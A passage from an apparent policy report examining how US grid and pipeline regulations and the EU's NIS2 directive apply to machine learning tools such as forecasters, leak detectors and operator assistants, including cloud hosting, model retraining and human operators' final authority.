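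The reading assistant is easier to host in the cloud. FERC staff found that companies generally had proper policies and controls when they kept protected information there, so a utility can load its diagrams into a hosted assistant if it manages access under R6. But at a control centre rated medium or high, a hosted version of the commanding assistant would face the same problem as the automated forecaster.

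A utility could also download a language model whose weights are public and run it on its own servers. It would then know exactly which version it had, and no vendor could change the model without notice. But it would have to buy the hardware and find staff to maintain the model, which will be hard for many smaller companies.

Low-impact systems may use the cloud because fewer requirements apply to them, but companies can outgrow the low rating. Folkerth (2026) reports in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that some smaller operators have built cloud-based control centres for their plants and are now crossing the 1,500 MW threshold. Once they cross it, they need evidence from their cloud provider, which will probably not supply it. An operator that had let a hosted AI agent control its batteries would have the same problem after crossing the threshold.

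### NERC's attempt to write cloud rules

NERC is trying to fix the problem through Project 2023-09. Folkerth, who works for ReliabilityFirst and sits on the drafting team, gives a personal account of the project. The existing standards protect devices inside a guarded network, but cloud providers sell services that may have no identifiable device behind them. The team spent much of 2025 trying to fit the cloud into these standards and gave up because it would have had to change too many of them.

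NERC is now writing a parallel "100 series" of standards. A company could keep the old standards for systems on its own premises but would have to use the new ones for any system with a cloud component. Each requirement would state an objective, and the company would explain in a system security plan how it meets that objective. According to HSI's *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026), an article from a compliance-training company, the plan would also record how the utility and its cloud provider divide their responsibilities.

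Standards based on objectives could suit machine learning better than a fixed list of software elements. An objective of preventing harmful changes would cover a new set of weights, whatever the version number. But much would depend on each company's written plan, because auditors mostly check whether the company followed it, and a company that never thought about model updates might leave them out. Companies that commented on the idea mostly supported it, but they asked for guidance on the plans, and many worried about running two sets of standards indefinitely.

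NERC raised the project's priority in early 2026 and aimed to post the standards for a first ballot in September. It published four draft standards in July for informal comment. The comment period closed on August 21, according to *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation from NERC's regional body in Texas. In August no standard in the series had been approved, and HSI expected a formal ballot later in the year (*NERC CIP 100 Series*, 2026). In mid-2025, Alrich estimated in Energy Central's *Will NERC have to audit the CSPs* that final approval was at least four to five years away. The higher priority may shorten that, but new rules would still need several ballots, FERC's approval and time for companies to prepare.

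Other federal action has not filled the gap. FERC declined to consider cloud deployment in Order No. 919, although the equipment maker GE Vernova had asked it to. The Department of Energy published a 244-page guide to cloud security for energy companies on December 1, 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* praises the guide as a reference for managing risk but notes that it is voluntary, disclaims any regulatory use and mentions the CIP standards only once.

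### Using machine learning to comply

Machine learning can also help a utility meet its duties, most obviously under CIP-015. That standard requires companies to monitor traffic inside their protected networks, because a firewall at the edge cannot stop an intruder already past it. They must collect data on network activity, detect anomalies and evaluate them. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* reports that FERC approved an expanded version, CIP-015-2, on August 10, 2026, with phased compliance dates.

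Control networks suit learned detectors well. A SCADA server polls the same devices at the same intervals all day, so normal traffic is repetitive and easy for an autoencoder to learn. If a maintenance laptop starts sending commands to breakers, that traffic will stand out. But if an intruder is already active when the utility collects its training data, the model may learn the intruder's traffic as normal. The detector may also produce many false alarms after a storm, when crews reconnect equipment in unusual sequences and staff are busiest.

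CIP-015 lets a utility choose its detection method. But a detector bought to comply may itself come under the CIP standards as an electronic access control or monitoring system. The utility would then have to meet the same access and change control requirements for the detector, and would struggle to host it in the cloud.

### Obstacle or safeguard

The strongest criticism of the standards is that they make some utilities less secure by discouraging the use of cloud services. Folkerth reports that security software installed on a company's own premises is becoming less capable and more expensive than cloud-based software. In Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, Alrich argues that the CIP standards keep utilities from using valuable cloud services even though no requirement forbids them, and that many companies are less secure as a result. Neither Folkerth nor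 Alrich measures the effect, for example by comparing incidents at utilities with and without cloud-based tools, so its size is unknown.

The case for the rules is that a cloud provider would control most or all of a hosted system's hardware, software and physical security, while the utility would remain accountable for the consequences. The two companies in FERC's 2025 audits had let outside services handle physical security and remote access without settling who was responsible for what. Without the rules, a utility could connect a vendor's language model to its SCADA system with responsibilities left just as unclear. No US grid standard written for AI would prevent this, nor could the voluntary guidance.

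However, the barrier is poorly matched to risk. The rules require much the same evidence for a cloud service that only watches for intruders as for one that opens breakers, although the second could do far more damage. For monitoring tools, the critics are probably right that the rules reduce security more than they improve it. It seems reasonable to keep the barrier for tools that can command equipment until the 100 series or something like it is in force.

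## The human operator's authority over grid decisions

The security standards control who can access a covered system and what software it runs. NERC's operating standards deal more directly with the quality of decisions. They require companies to put certified people at the controls, to act when the grid is in danger and to check the analysis their operators rely on. NERC wrote them assuming that a person makes the decisions and software supports that person.

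### Who may sit at the controls

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard (PER-003-2) requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators (which run high-voltage lines), and balancing authorities (which match generation to demand) to staff their real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators. A transmission operator's staff must show competence in five areas, including emergency operations, voltage, and protection and control, none of which is devoted to judging a model's output.

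A company proves that it complies with PER-003 by providing a list of positions, copies of certificates and work schedules. These records show who was on duty but not how that person reached a decision, so they would not change if a model began to supply every recommendation in the control room.

Removing the operator altogether is harder. Uncertified staff may perform reliability tasks, but only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility". The drafting team for an earlier version told commenters that no trainee should be left in control of the grid (NERC, 2010). A model is hard to treat as a trainee, because the exception covers "personnel" and because an operator can't supervise software effectively if it acts faster than they can follow. A company that let a model run an operating position overnight without a certified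 operator would probably violate the standard. Its best defence would be that a fully automated task no longer has an operating position to staff, which the wording doesn't clearly rule out.

PER-003 does not cover generator operators, so a company that controls 20 battery plants from one room does not need a certified operator under this standard.

### The duty to act

NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) makes the company responsible for keeping the grid reliable. Under Requirements R1 and R2, transmission operators and balancing authorities must act, either directly or by issuing "Operating Instructions" to others. A company therefore cannot excuse a failure to act by saying that a model recommended waiting. The standard does not require the action to be manual. When a line exceeds its limits, the company must start its plan to bring the line back within them, and it may offer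 the settings of automatically switched equipment as evidence that it did so.

Other companies, including generators and local distributors, must obey an Operating Instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. If the commanding assistant told a power plant to cut its output, the plant could reasonably argue that nobody had issued an instruction, so an operator would have to adopt the message first.

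TOP-001-6 does not state that individual operators may overrule their software. The authority it expressly requires companies to give them, under R16 and R17, is to approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment and of "monitoring and assessment capabilities". This authority could partly fill the gap that CIP-010 leaves around model updates. If the model is part of the utility's assessment capability and retraining counts as maintenance, operators must have the authority to refuse or postpone the update. A vendor might argue that its hosted model is not the utility's equipment, or that an update without downtime is not maintenance.

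### When a model supplies the analysis

Transmission operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. The assessment covers present conditions and what would happen if, for example, a line or generator failed. Many companies first use a state estimator, which combines meter readings with a model of the network to calculate voltages and flows. They then run a contingency analysis, which simulates hundreds or thousands of failures, one after another, and lists those that would overload equipment.

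TOP-010-1(i) is the closest the grid standards come to a rule on whether a model works. Its Requirement R3 requires each transmission operator to have criteria for the quality of the analysis used in real-time assessments, a way to indicate that quality, and a procedure for addressing problems. NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019), a compliance guide, extends this to backup tools and to analysis bought from third parties. A utility that used a vendor's neural network for contingency analysis would therefore need quality criteria for that model.

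The guide's examples suit conventional software. They include the number of steps a calculation took, the number of simulated failures it could not solve, and whether the readings at the two ends of a line roughly agree. A conventional power-flow calculation usually reports when it cannot find a solution. A neural network has no equivalent failure to report and returns a plausible number even for a grid unlike any in its training data, so the utility would need other criteria. For instance, it could rerun 50 of the network's 2,000 simulated failures with conventional software every half hour and reject the whole set if any predicted flow differed by more than 5%.

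R3 does not require this or any other particular test, because each company sets its own criteria. An auditor can check that the company has criteria and follows them, but has little basis for objecting that they are too weak. The company also does not have to show the quality indicator to its operators, since support engineers may monitor it instead. An operator could then make the final decision on a recommendation without knowing that an engineer doubted the analysis behind it.

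R3 applies only to the tools used in these assessments. It probably doesn't cover the forecaster, or the reading assistant when it only retrieves manuals. It covers an advisory anomaly detector if the company uses the detector's results in the half-hourly assessment.

### NERC's position on the final say

In a November 2024 white paper, its first extended statement on AI in real-time operations, NERC argued that the human operator should have the final say. The paper also included an industry survey and described different ways people and machines could share the work. NERC's 2024 comments to the Department of Energy had focused on how AI could improve reliability.

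The white paper is voluntary, and NERC does not appear to have published a follow-up other than a brief discussion of AI in its January 2026 roadmap. NERC has also been considering using AI itself, which its board's technology committee discussed at a meeting in Calgary, according to RTO Insider's *NERC 'Leaning into AI' for Online Assistance* (2025).

The regional bodies have kept to the same position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the Texas regional body, Dziho (2026) called AI a tool and "not a replacement for engineers or operators". Dziho advised companies to have humans review AI recommendations and to fit AI into the existing NERC standards. That advice is workable for security and the half-hourly assessments, but the existing standards contain no test of how good the human review is.

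### Three premises

The case for giving a human the final say rests on the assumptions that the operator has time to judge a recommendation, has information that does not come from the tool, and will overrule the tool when it is wrong. These assumptions also matter outside the grid standards, because the EU's AI Act, CISA's guidance and US pipeline control-room rules all give human oversight some role.

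How much time the operator has to act depends on the decision. Staff have most of an hour to correct a bad demand forecast, but a short circuit on a high-voltage line must be cleared in a fraction of a second, so relays do it. New kinds of demand are adding to the fast events. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports that NERC has seen large electricity users, a category that includes data centres, cut their consumption or make it oscillate within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

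Decisions that take minutes, such as how to relieve an overloaded line, fall between these extremes. A good model can help by producing options sooner. ERCOT presents machine learning as a way for operators to make "more informed and faster decisions during critical moments", but these two benefits can conflict. If a tool saves four minutes, the operator can use them to check its answer, unless the company comes to expect the decision four minutes earlier.

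Operators can also find independent information more easily for some tools than for others. They can check a demand forecast against meter readings, but a contingency analysis describes failures that have not happened, so they can check it only with a second calculation. Even that calculation may not be independent if both use data from the same faulty sensor.

Dziho's talk includes a small demonstration of the problem, in which Dziho trained a model to label points on a simulated 180-point distribution network as normal or at risk of voltage trouble. The model labelled about 84% of its test cases correctly. Of its 18 warnings, 16 were correct, so an operator would have had good reason to trust its alarms. But 5 of the 27 points it labelled normal were at risk. Operators tend to investigate alarms, and nothing on the screen would have prompted them to investigate those five. The error rates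 do not carry over to commercial tools, because the demonstration used a single snapshot of an artificial network, but any detector that people consult mainly when it raises an alarm has this weakness.

The blackout of August 14, 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows that independent information can fail to help operators. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, contained no machine learning. It stopped working nearly two hours before the final cascade, and the operators did not notice. Callers from neighbouring grids reported disturbances that FirstEnergy's screens did not show, but the operators were slow to conclude that the screens were wrong. Once the cascade began, it spread across the region in minutes.

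Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by giving some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with it missed events that the computer did not report, and some followed its wrong recommendations even though other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted them.

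The participants were not professional pilots, and a certified grid operator might be more sceptical. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of such research, that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Most of that research was done outside grid control rooms, so how often grid operators would accept bad advice is unknown. Still, the research suggests that a NERC certificate is weak evidence for the third premise.

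Operators can also reject correct recommendations. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The operator catches 60 of the wrong ones but also rejects 2% of the 9,900 right ones. Human review then leaves 40 of the tool's errors and adds 198 new ones. Review may still be worthwhile, because rejecting good advice often costs only some money, while accepting bad advice could black out a city. But the benefit depends on how often each kind of error occurs and how much harm it does, and no NERC standard requires companies to measure either.

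A utility could measure how often its operators catch bad recommendations by mixing known bad ones with good ones in a training simulator. It could also have operators record their own judgement before they see the model's recommendation. Real decisions would be harder to study if, as the expert Wilden quotes believes, most utilities lack the necessary records.

### Protection that already acts alone

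Protective relays disconnect lines without an operator's approval, so any argument that a person must make every important grid decision has to account for them. A relay normally isolates the faulty equipment, while a remedial action scheme automatically responds to a wider problem by changing other parts of the grid. A simple scheme might disconnect two generators if a pair of lines fails while a third is carrying more than 900 MW. Without the scheme, the third line could overload before an operator had read the alarm.

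People still make the decision in these cases, but in advance. Engineers choose the conditions and the response, and other engineers review them. NERC's standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), requires a scheme's owner to resolve any reliability issues and get approval from every reviewing reliability coordinator. The coordinators must finish their review before a new or functionally modified scheme enters service, according to FERC. A planning coordinator then re-evaluates each scheme at least every five years, partly to see whether it still works as the grid changes. Owners must also test the working scheme. NERC gave them six years to complete the first test of most schemes and 12 years for those with limited impact.

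This review is much closer to what a learned model needs than anything in the CIP standards, because it examines what the scheme does to the grid before the scheme can do any harm. PRC-012-2 also counts changes to a scheme's logic as functional modifications, unless they only correct existing errors. New weights would ordinarily change the logic, so retraining should trigger a new review even if the version number stayed the same. A vendor could describe retraining as error correction, but would have to explain why the rest of the model's behaviour had not changed.

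### Whether a learned model could pass

Engineers are already working on learned models for protection and emergency control. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a report from an engineering committee on relays, lists neural networks for detecting high-impedance faults among emerging applications. These faults, such as a fallen wire on dry ground, draw too little current for many ordinary relays to detect. PNNL, a US national laboratory, has described HADREC, a system for real-time emergency control that uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error.

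PRC-012-2 does not prohibit such a model, but its reviewers would struggle to examine one. The simple scheme above depends on whether each of two lines is in service and whether the flow on a third exceeds 900 MW. A team can test all eight combinations in an afternoon. A neural network might read 50 continuous measurements. Even if engineers divided each into ten levels, there would be 10^50 combinations. They could simulate millions of cases and still miss a small range of conditions in which the network disconnects the wrong generators.

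A model that kept learning in service would almost certainly fail review, because it would no longer be the scheme the coordinator approved. A frozen model has a better chance, particularly if a simple rule limits it. The rule might let the network choose which generators to disconnect, but only after conventional logic has confirmed that two lines are out, and never more than 300 MW in total. Reviewers could then study the worst choice available to the network without predicting which choice it would make. The limit would also remove some of the network's advantage, because it would often exclude the unusual cases in which the network might outperform a fixed rule.

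The anomaly detector that trips breakers might avoid this review. NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes ordinary protection, which detects faults on equipment and isolates the faulty equipment. A learned detector that opened the breaker on its own faulty line would probably count as ordinary protection, so PRC-012-2 would not require a reliability coordinator to approve it first. Other standards cover relay maintenance and the investigation of false trips, but an investigation begins only after the line has gone out of service.

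## Pipeline rules: TSA's security directives and federal safety regulation

Until 2021 the United States had no binding cybersecurity rules for pipelines comparable to the CIP standards. Congress authorised TSA to regulate pipeline security in 2007, but the agency relied on voluntary guidelines, according to *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, a note by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. PHMSA, the pipeline safety agency, already had binding rules on control rooms and leak detection. A leak detector that uses machine learning can fall under both agencies' rules, because TSA's cover attackers and PHMSA's cover whether staff and equipment notice trouble and handle it well, whatever the cause.

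### Colonial Pipeline and the directives

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, found ransomware on its office computers. The attackers had logged in through an old remote-access account without multi-factor authentication. Colonial had no evidence that they had reached the control system, but it shut down the pipeline as a precaution and did not restart it for five days. Many filling stations in the Southeast ran dry. TSA issued its cybersecurity requirements for pipelines after the attack, as CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners* recounts.

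DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) traces the history of two series of TSA directives, which began within about ten weeks of each other. The first series (01) requires operators to report cyber incidents to CISA, keep a cybersecurity coordinator on call at all hours, and assess their own weaknesses. The second (02) requires them to protect their systems. TSA issues both under an emergency power that lets it skip public comment, and a directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it. Each version expires after about a year, so TSA keeps renewing the directives.

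The 02 series originally required specific measures. Industry groups complained that the rules ignored differences in how pipelines run and use technology, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*. In July 2022 TSA (2022) announced a performance-based version. TSA now sets outcomes, such as keeping an intrusion into the office network from disrupting the pipeline, and each operator writes a Cybersecurity Implementation Plan explaining how it will achieve them. Once TSA approves the plan, its inspectors check that the operator is following it.

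The directives bind only operators that TSA has notified. In a January filing, TSA (2026) put the number at 100, out of more than 2,200 operators in the country. Those 100 carry 85% of the hazardous liquids and natural gas that move by pipeline.

Version 02G appears to be in force now. TSA lists 02F under May 3, 2025, and BlastWave's *TSA SD Pipeline-2021-02G The Coverage Map* (2026), a security vendor's compliance guide, gives 02G's term as May 3, 2026, to May 2, 2027. The requirements seem to have changed little since version 02E, which TSA published in *Renewal with revision to the Security Directive (SD) Pipeline-2021-02 series* (2024). BlastWave's guide and Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), another vendor's summary, both match 02E's structure. The details below come from 02E.

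In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule that would build on the directives and also cover some other surface transport operators, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. TSA does not appear to have finalized the rule, since it renewed the emergency directive in May 2026 and would have had little reason to do so if a permanent rule were in place.

Version 02E does not mention AI, so whether a machine learning tool falls under the directive depends on the general definition of a Critical Cyber System. The DHS notice ratifying this version mentions AI once, in a warning that attackers have begun testing malware developed with AI.

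### What makes a system critical

A Critical Cyber System is any information or operational technology system "or data" that, if compromised or exploited, could cause an operational disruption. An operational disruption is a deviation from, or interruption of, the operator's "business critical functions". Each operator determines those functions based on its operational needs and the expectations of its supply chain. If TSA disagrees with an operator's list of systems, it can add to the list after consulting the operator.

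This definition is broader than NERC's. It has no 15-minute limit, and it includes business services, so a billing system counts if the company would stop deliveries without it. It also includes data, so a model's weights or training data could themselves be critical, wherever the company stores them. The forecaster probably falls outside the CIP standards when staff read its output, but it could count at a pipeline company. If an intruder corrupted its predictions and the company sent too little fuel to a terminal two days later, that would be an operational disruption.

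An advisory anomaly detector that looks for leaks probably meets the definition because an intruder who set off false alarms could stop the pipeline. This could happen at a company with a policy like Enbridge's, which treats every notification as a leak until disproved.

The tripping detector clearly meets the definition. An intruder who silenced the detector would do more harm, but that case fits less neatly because oil would keep reaching customers, at least until someone found the spill. An operator that defined its critical functions purely as deliveries could argue that nothing had been disrupted. That argument is weak, because a large spill eventually closes the line, but the definition is plainly built around lost supply more than harm to people or rivers.

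The commanding assistant also meets the definition. The reading assistant is a less clear case. Losing it would disrupt very little if staff have another copy of their procedures. But a compromised assistant could give a controller the wrong order for closing valves, and the definition requires only that disruption "could result". TSA could reasonably argue for adding it to the list.

### The required measures

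The directive applies six main kinds of measure to Critical Cyber Systems.

| Measure | What the operator must do | Effect on a machine learning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Divide networks into zones, list all outside connections to the control network, and prevent unauthorised traffic between zones | The operator must list a cloud tool's link to the control network and defend it |
| Access control | Use multi-factor authentication or an equivalent, grant only necessary privileges, and limit shared accounts | An assistant's account should have few permissions |
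| Monitoring | Detect intrusions, block unauthorised code, keep logs, and audit unusual outside traffic | An agent that writes and runs its own scripts needs authorisation |
| Patching | Keep critical security patches current, or explain what other protection is in place | Applies to the software around a model, but new weights are seldom a security patch |
| Incident response | Plan how to contain an attack and isolate networks, with exercises every year | Isolation may cut off a tool in the cloud |
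| Assessment | Assess at least a third of the plan's measures each year and all of them within three years | Tests whether the tool is secure, not whether it is accurate |

The isolation requirement can disable cloud-hosted leak detection. An operator must be able to separate its control network from its office network when an attack on the office network threatens safety. If a leak detector's data travels through the office network to a vendor's cloud, isolating the control network would also disable the detector. Controllers would then be running the pipeline during an attack without one of their main warnings. The operator could stop the flow, as Colonial did, or keep a simpler detector on its own premises. The directive requires the operator to list dependencies between the two networks, which should reveal the problem, but it does not specify a remedy.

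An operator that hires a company to perform some of the required security measures remains solely responsible for compliance. This would apply if a vendor monitored the operator's network with a learned intrusion detector.

### Plans compared with itemised standards

A plan written by the operator can address machine learning sooner than a list set in a standard can. If an operator's plan requires every new set of weights for its leak detector to pass a test before use, the operator has to follow that procedure once TSA approves the plan, and inspectors can enforce it. To require the same test across the grid, NERC would probably have to add weights to the five baseline elements in CIP-010, ballot the change and send it to FERC. Jason Christopher of Dragos, which sells security products to these companies, rightly praised the directive in comments to SecurityWeek for accommodating differences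 between companies' systems and operations.

However, nothing in 02E would prompt an operator to write such a procedure. TSA could approve a plan that never mentions models, because the required outcomes concern attacks. An operator must request an amendment to its plan when it permanently changes an approved policy, procedure or measure, or acquires a new capability for meeting the requirements. A learned intrusion detector would be such a capability, though the operator could use it for up to 50 days before filing the request. A retrained leak detector would need no amendment unless the plan already described how the operator handles retraining.

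Compliance also takes each operator about 800 hours a year, according to TSA's 2026 filing: 400 to keep its implementation plan current, 80 for its incident response plan, 160 for assessments and 160 for records. Across 100 operators, that accounts for all but 231 of the 80,231 hours reported in PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*, and the rest are for voluntary security reviews. Large companies can handle this work, but it would be a heavier burden for the 2,100 or so operators that TSA has not notified.

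The early plans suggest that results can be uneven. In TSA's study of three operators, first submissions between 2021 and 2023 often went through several revisions because the companies were unsure what TSA wanted and how much detail to give. TSA resolved the confusion in individual meetings and has since approved every operator's implementation and assessment plans. NERC may face the same problem on a larger scale with its proposed cloud standards, which also rely on company plans. Even if a quarter of the entities subject to the CIP standards used the cloud for covered systems, auditors would have about four times as many plans to read as TSA does.

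Outsiders would find it hard to check whether TSA's approved plans are consistent, because the plans, assessments and annual reports are "sensitive security information", which only people with a need to know may see. This secrecy is reasonable, since a plan describes a pipeline's defences. But two companies could use the same leak detector, one testing every update and the other testing none, and no outsider could tell. Grid companies' compliance records are mostly confidential too, although the CIP duties are public and FERC publishes lessons from its audits each year, including the 2026 lesson on AI tools.

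TSA could publish something similar without exposing any company. The directive already allows DHS, TSA's parent department, to use submitted information in reports once it has removed company-specific data. A few pages on how 100 operators handle machine learning would be useful to the other 2,100. For a small group of large companies, the plan-based approach seems the better fit for new technology, provided that TSA's reviewers ask about it, which the public has no way to check.

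### Control-room management

PHMSA's control-room rules deal more with how well an alarm works. Section 192.631 of the federal pipeline safety regulations applies to gas pipelines, and the nearly identical section 195.446 applies to pipelines carrying hazardous liquids, such as crude oil and petrol. Operators must write and follow procedures covering, among other things, controllers' authority, the information on their screens, fatigue, alarms, training and changes to equipment. Operators of some smaller gas systems must follow only the provisions on fatigue and compliance.

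The regulations define a controller as a qualified individual who monitors and controls the pipeline remotely and has "operational authority and accountability". A language model is not an individual and can't be accountable, so the commanding assistant could not replace the controller, though it could send commands under the controller's authority. The operator must also define the role and qualifications of anyone who may overrule a controller's technical decisions. That provision is written for people, and a company that let software overrule its controllers would struggle to comply.

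At least once a calendar year, these rules require an operator to test its communication plan for running the pipeline manually. PHMSA cited the rules in May 2022 when it proposed nearly $1 million in penalties against Colonial. It alleged, among other things, that the company had not prepared adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and argued that this had made the fuel shortage worse. The testing requirement also gives an operator a reason to keep the skills and instruments it would need if a machine learning tool failed.

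### Alarms from a learned leak detector

Each operator that uses a SCADA system must have an alarm management plan, including a process to ensure that safety-related alarms are accurate and support safe operation. Every month, the operator must identify safety-related points that have produced false alarms or had their alarms switched off. At least once a calendar year, it must verify alarm set points and check that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms.

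The accuracy requirement goes further than anything in TSA's directive, because it applies even if no attacker is involved. If a leak detector becomes unreliable when the pipeline starts carrying a different product, the operator has to deal with it. Checking the set point would not be enough, because retraining can raise a detector's scores while its threshold stays as documented.

A small increase in the false-alarm rate can take up much of a controller's shift. Suppose the detector scores the pipeline once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, and raises a false alarm 0.5% of the time. At 15 minutes per investigation, the roughly seven false alarms a day take a controller nearly two hours. If the vendor then makes the model more sensitive to small leaks and the rate rises to 2%, there are about 29 false alarms a day, which take more than seven hours. The annual workload review should catch this,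 but reviews can be up to 15 months apart, and the vendor could release many updates in that time.

At the lower rate, a pipeline with one real leak a year would still produce more than 2,600 false alarms for every true one. Controllers who see that record will be tempted to explain alarms away. Something like this happened near Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010, when an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured. Control-centre staff attributed the leak-detection alarms to a gap in the column of oil inside the pipe, which can produce similar readings, and restarted the line twice. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the spill lasted more than 17 hours and that about four-fifths of the oil escaped during the two restarts.

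That system used no machine learning. A better model might have distinguished a rupture from a gap in the oil, but it would have helped only if the staff had believed it. An autoencoder's warning could be harder to believe, because its basic output is a score showing that the readings are unusual, not why. An operator could add a display of the pressure and flow readings that contributed most to the score. The control-room rules require that controllers have adequate information, but they don't specifically call for such an explanation.

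### Validating the detector

Section 195.444 requires most pipelines carrying hazardous liquids to have an effective leak-detection system, and the operator must evaluate whether the system protects the public, property and the environment. Software that alerts the controller to a possible leak counts as "computational pipeline monitoring", whether it uses a physical model or a neural network. It must comply with API RP 1130, an industry standard on designing, operating and testing such software. Operators can test the software by withdrawing liquid from the line or by feeding the software simulated leak data.

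The testing requirement is an advantage over the grid's security standards, but it suits software that rarely changes. API RP 1130 calls for a test when the operator installs a system and again every five years. A vendor that retrained its model monthly would release about 60 versions between tests. Section 195.134 might close this gap, because it applies the standard's design criteria to each "replaced component" of an existing system. An inspector could argue that a new file of weights is a replaced component, but the vendor would probably reply that it had only tuned the old one. PHMSA has no well-known interpretation that settles the question.

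A learned detector can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Real leaks are rare, so a developer may train the model on simulated ones. If the operator then tests it with the same simulator, a good result shows little about leaks that the simulator represents badly. Withdrawing liquid from the line is a better test, though it costs more and can safely reproduce only small leaks. A model that keeps retraining on recent data may also learn to treat a slow leak as normal.

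Gas pipelines have no equivalent requirement for leak-detection software, though their operators must survey for leaks periodically and follow the control-room rules. The same neural network could therefore need testing under API RP 1130 on an oil pipeline but not on a gas pipeline.

The version of the detector that trips the valve needs more scrutiny on a liquid pipeline, because stopping a long column of moving oil too quickly creates a pressure surge that can damage the pipe. PHMSA's rules limit the pressure an operator may allow during a surge, whether a person or a program closes the valve. The operator would therefore have to study what happens when the detector trips falsely at full flow, and might have to make the valve close more slowly.

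### PHMSA's recent work

PHMSA does not appear to have proposed or issued any rule or guidance on operators' use of AI in 2025 or 2026. Its administrator, Paul Roberti, discussed AI as a threat in a November 2026 interview, according to the description of NGI's *New Rules for a New Era*. The description mentions cyberattacks on gas export terminals.

The agency's closest proposal, from April 2026, would address using remote sensing, such as satellites, to patrol pipeline routes. The current gas rule allows patrols by "other appropriate means", which is broad enough to allow almost any new technology. According to PHMSA, some commenters on an earlier version asked for a definition of what a patrol must be able to detect. The Pipeline Safety Trust, a watchdog group, asked for more explanation and raised concerns about how well satellites perform. A leak detector based on machine learning would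 raise much the same issues. A rule that lets operators choose their method needs some measure of performance, because without one an operator can adopt a worse method and still comply.

Since April 24, 2026, PHMSA has posted requests for interpretation of its rules online and let the public comment for up to 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Safety Goes Public* (2026). An operator could ask whether retraining a model counts as replacing a component, and anyone could read the answer. TSA's exchanges with operators are confidential, so the public can't comment on the questions or read the answers.

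Better incident data would also help. According to PolicyRisk's *Agency Seeks Comments on Pipeline Reporting Forms*, PHMSA has proposed that its incident reports use a single list of contributing factors, including control room operations and leak detection. An operator could record a neural network's failure under leak detection, but that category alone would not distinguish it from a conventional system's failure.

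Congress may add to PHMSA's work. A Senate Commerce Committee bill would create a national centre for leak detection on hazardous liquid pipelines, which could be a good place to test learned detectors. In the House, Representative Brian Fitzpatrick threatened in July to oppose pipeline safety legislation unless it included his proposals, such as multimillion-dollar penalties for operators that fail to address or report leaks (Portuondo, 2026, *Pipeline safety talks face new hurdle as Fitzpatrick draws red line*). Such penalties would give operators a stronger reason to find leaks early, and perhaps to buy more sensitive detectors, which also raise more false alarms.

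## NIS2: duties on the whole company

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, places its duties on companies, whereas the North American grid standards and TSA's directives attach most of theirs to particular computer systems. A company that works in a listed sector and is large enough must protect all the network and information systems it uses for its operations or services. For a utility, that includes its forecasting model, whether or not the model could disturb the grid within 15 minutes.

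### Sector and size

NIS2, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), lists sectors in two annexes. Annex I covers "sectors of high criticality", including energy and water.

| Sector or subsector | Companies in Annex I |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Producers, suppliers, transmission and distribution operators, market operators, charging-point operators, and companies that offer aggregation, demand response or storage |
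| District heating and cooling | Operators |
| Oil | Pipeline operators, companies that produce, refine, treat or store oil, and bodies that hold emergency stocks |
| Gas | Suppliers, operators of transmission, distribution, storage, liquefied gas and treatment facilities, and other natural gas companies |
| Hydrogen | Companies that produce, store or transmit it |
| Drinking water | Suppliers and distributors, except distributors for which water is a non-essential part of the business |
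| Waste water | Companies that collect, treat or dispose of it, with a similar exception |

The list includes local electricity distribution, which US law leaves out of the federal grid standards.

NIS2 normally covers a company of a type listed in its annexes if the company is at least medium-sized, meaning it has 50 or more staff, or its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. An "essential entity" is usually an Annex I company larger than medium-sized, with at least 250 staff, or with turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Most other companies that NIS2 covers are "important entities". A small water company does not count as large merely because a town council owns it.

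Because the threshold applies to the company rather than the plant, NIS2 covers a large utility's 5 MW wind farm, which would be too small for the CIP standards. But company size can also be a poor guide to risk. An aggregator with 30 staff and €8 million in turnover could use one model to control 2,000 MW of other people's batteries and still be too small for NIS2. A member state can apply NIS2 to such a company, but would first have to identify it as, for example, the only provider of an essential service or a company whose failure could seriously affect public safety.

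Annex I also includes cloud providers, data centres and companies that manage other companies' IT. A vendor that hosts the forecaster may therefore have its own security duties, whereas under the CIP standards the utility has to get evidence from a vendor that NERC does not regulate. A vendor that only sells model weights for the utility to run probably falls outside these categories.

### Buying and building the three tools

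Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage security risks. They must include at least:

- risk analysis and security policies
- incident handling
- business continuity, including backups
- supply-chain security
- security in acquiring, developing and maintaining systems
- procedures for assessing whether the measures work
- basic cyber hygiene and training
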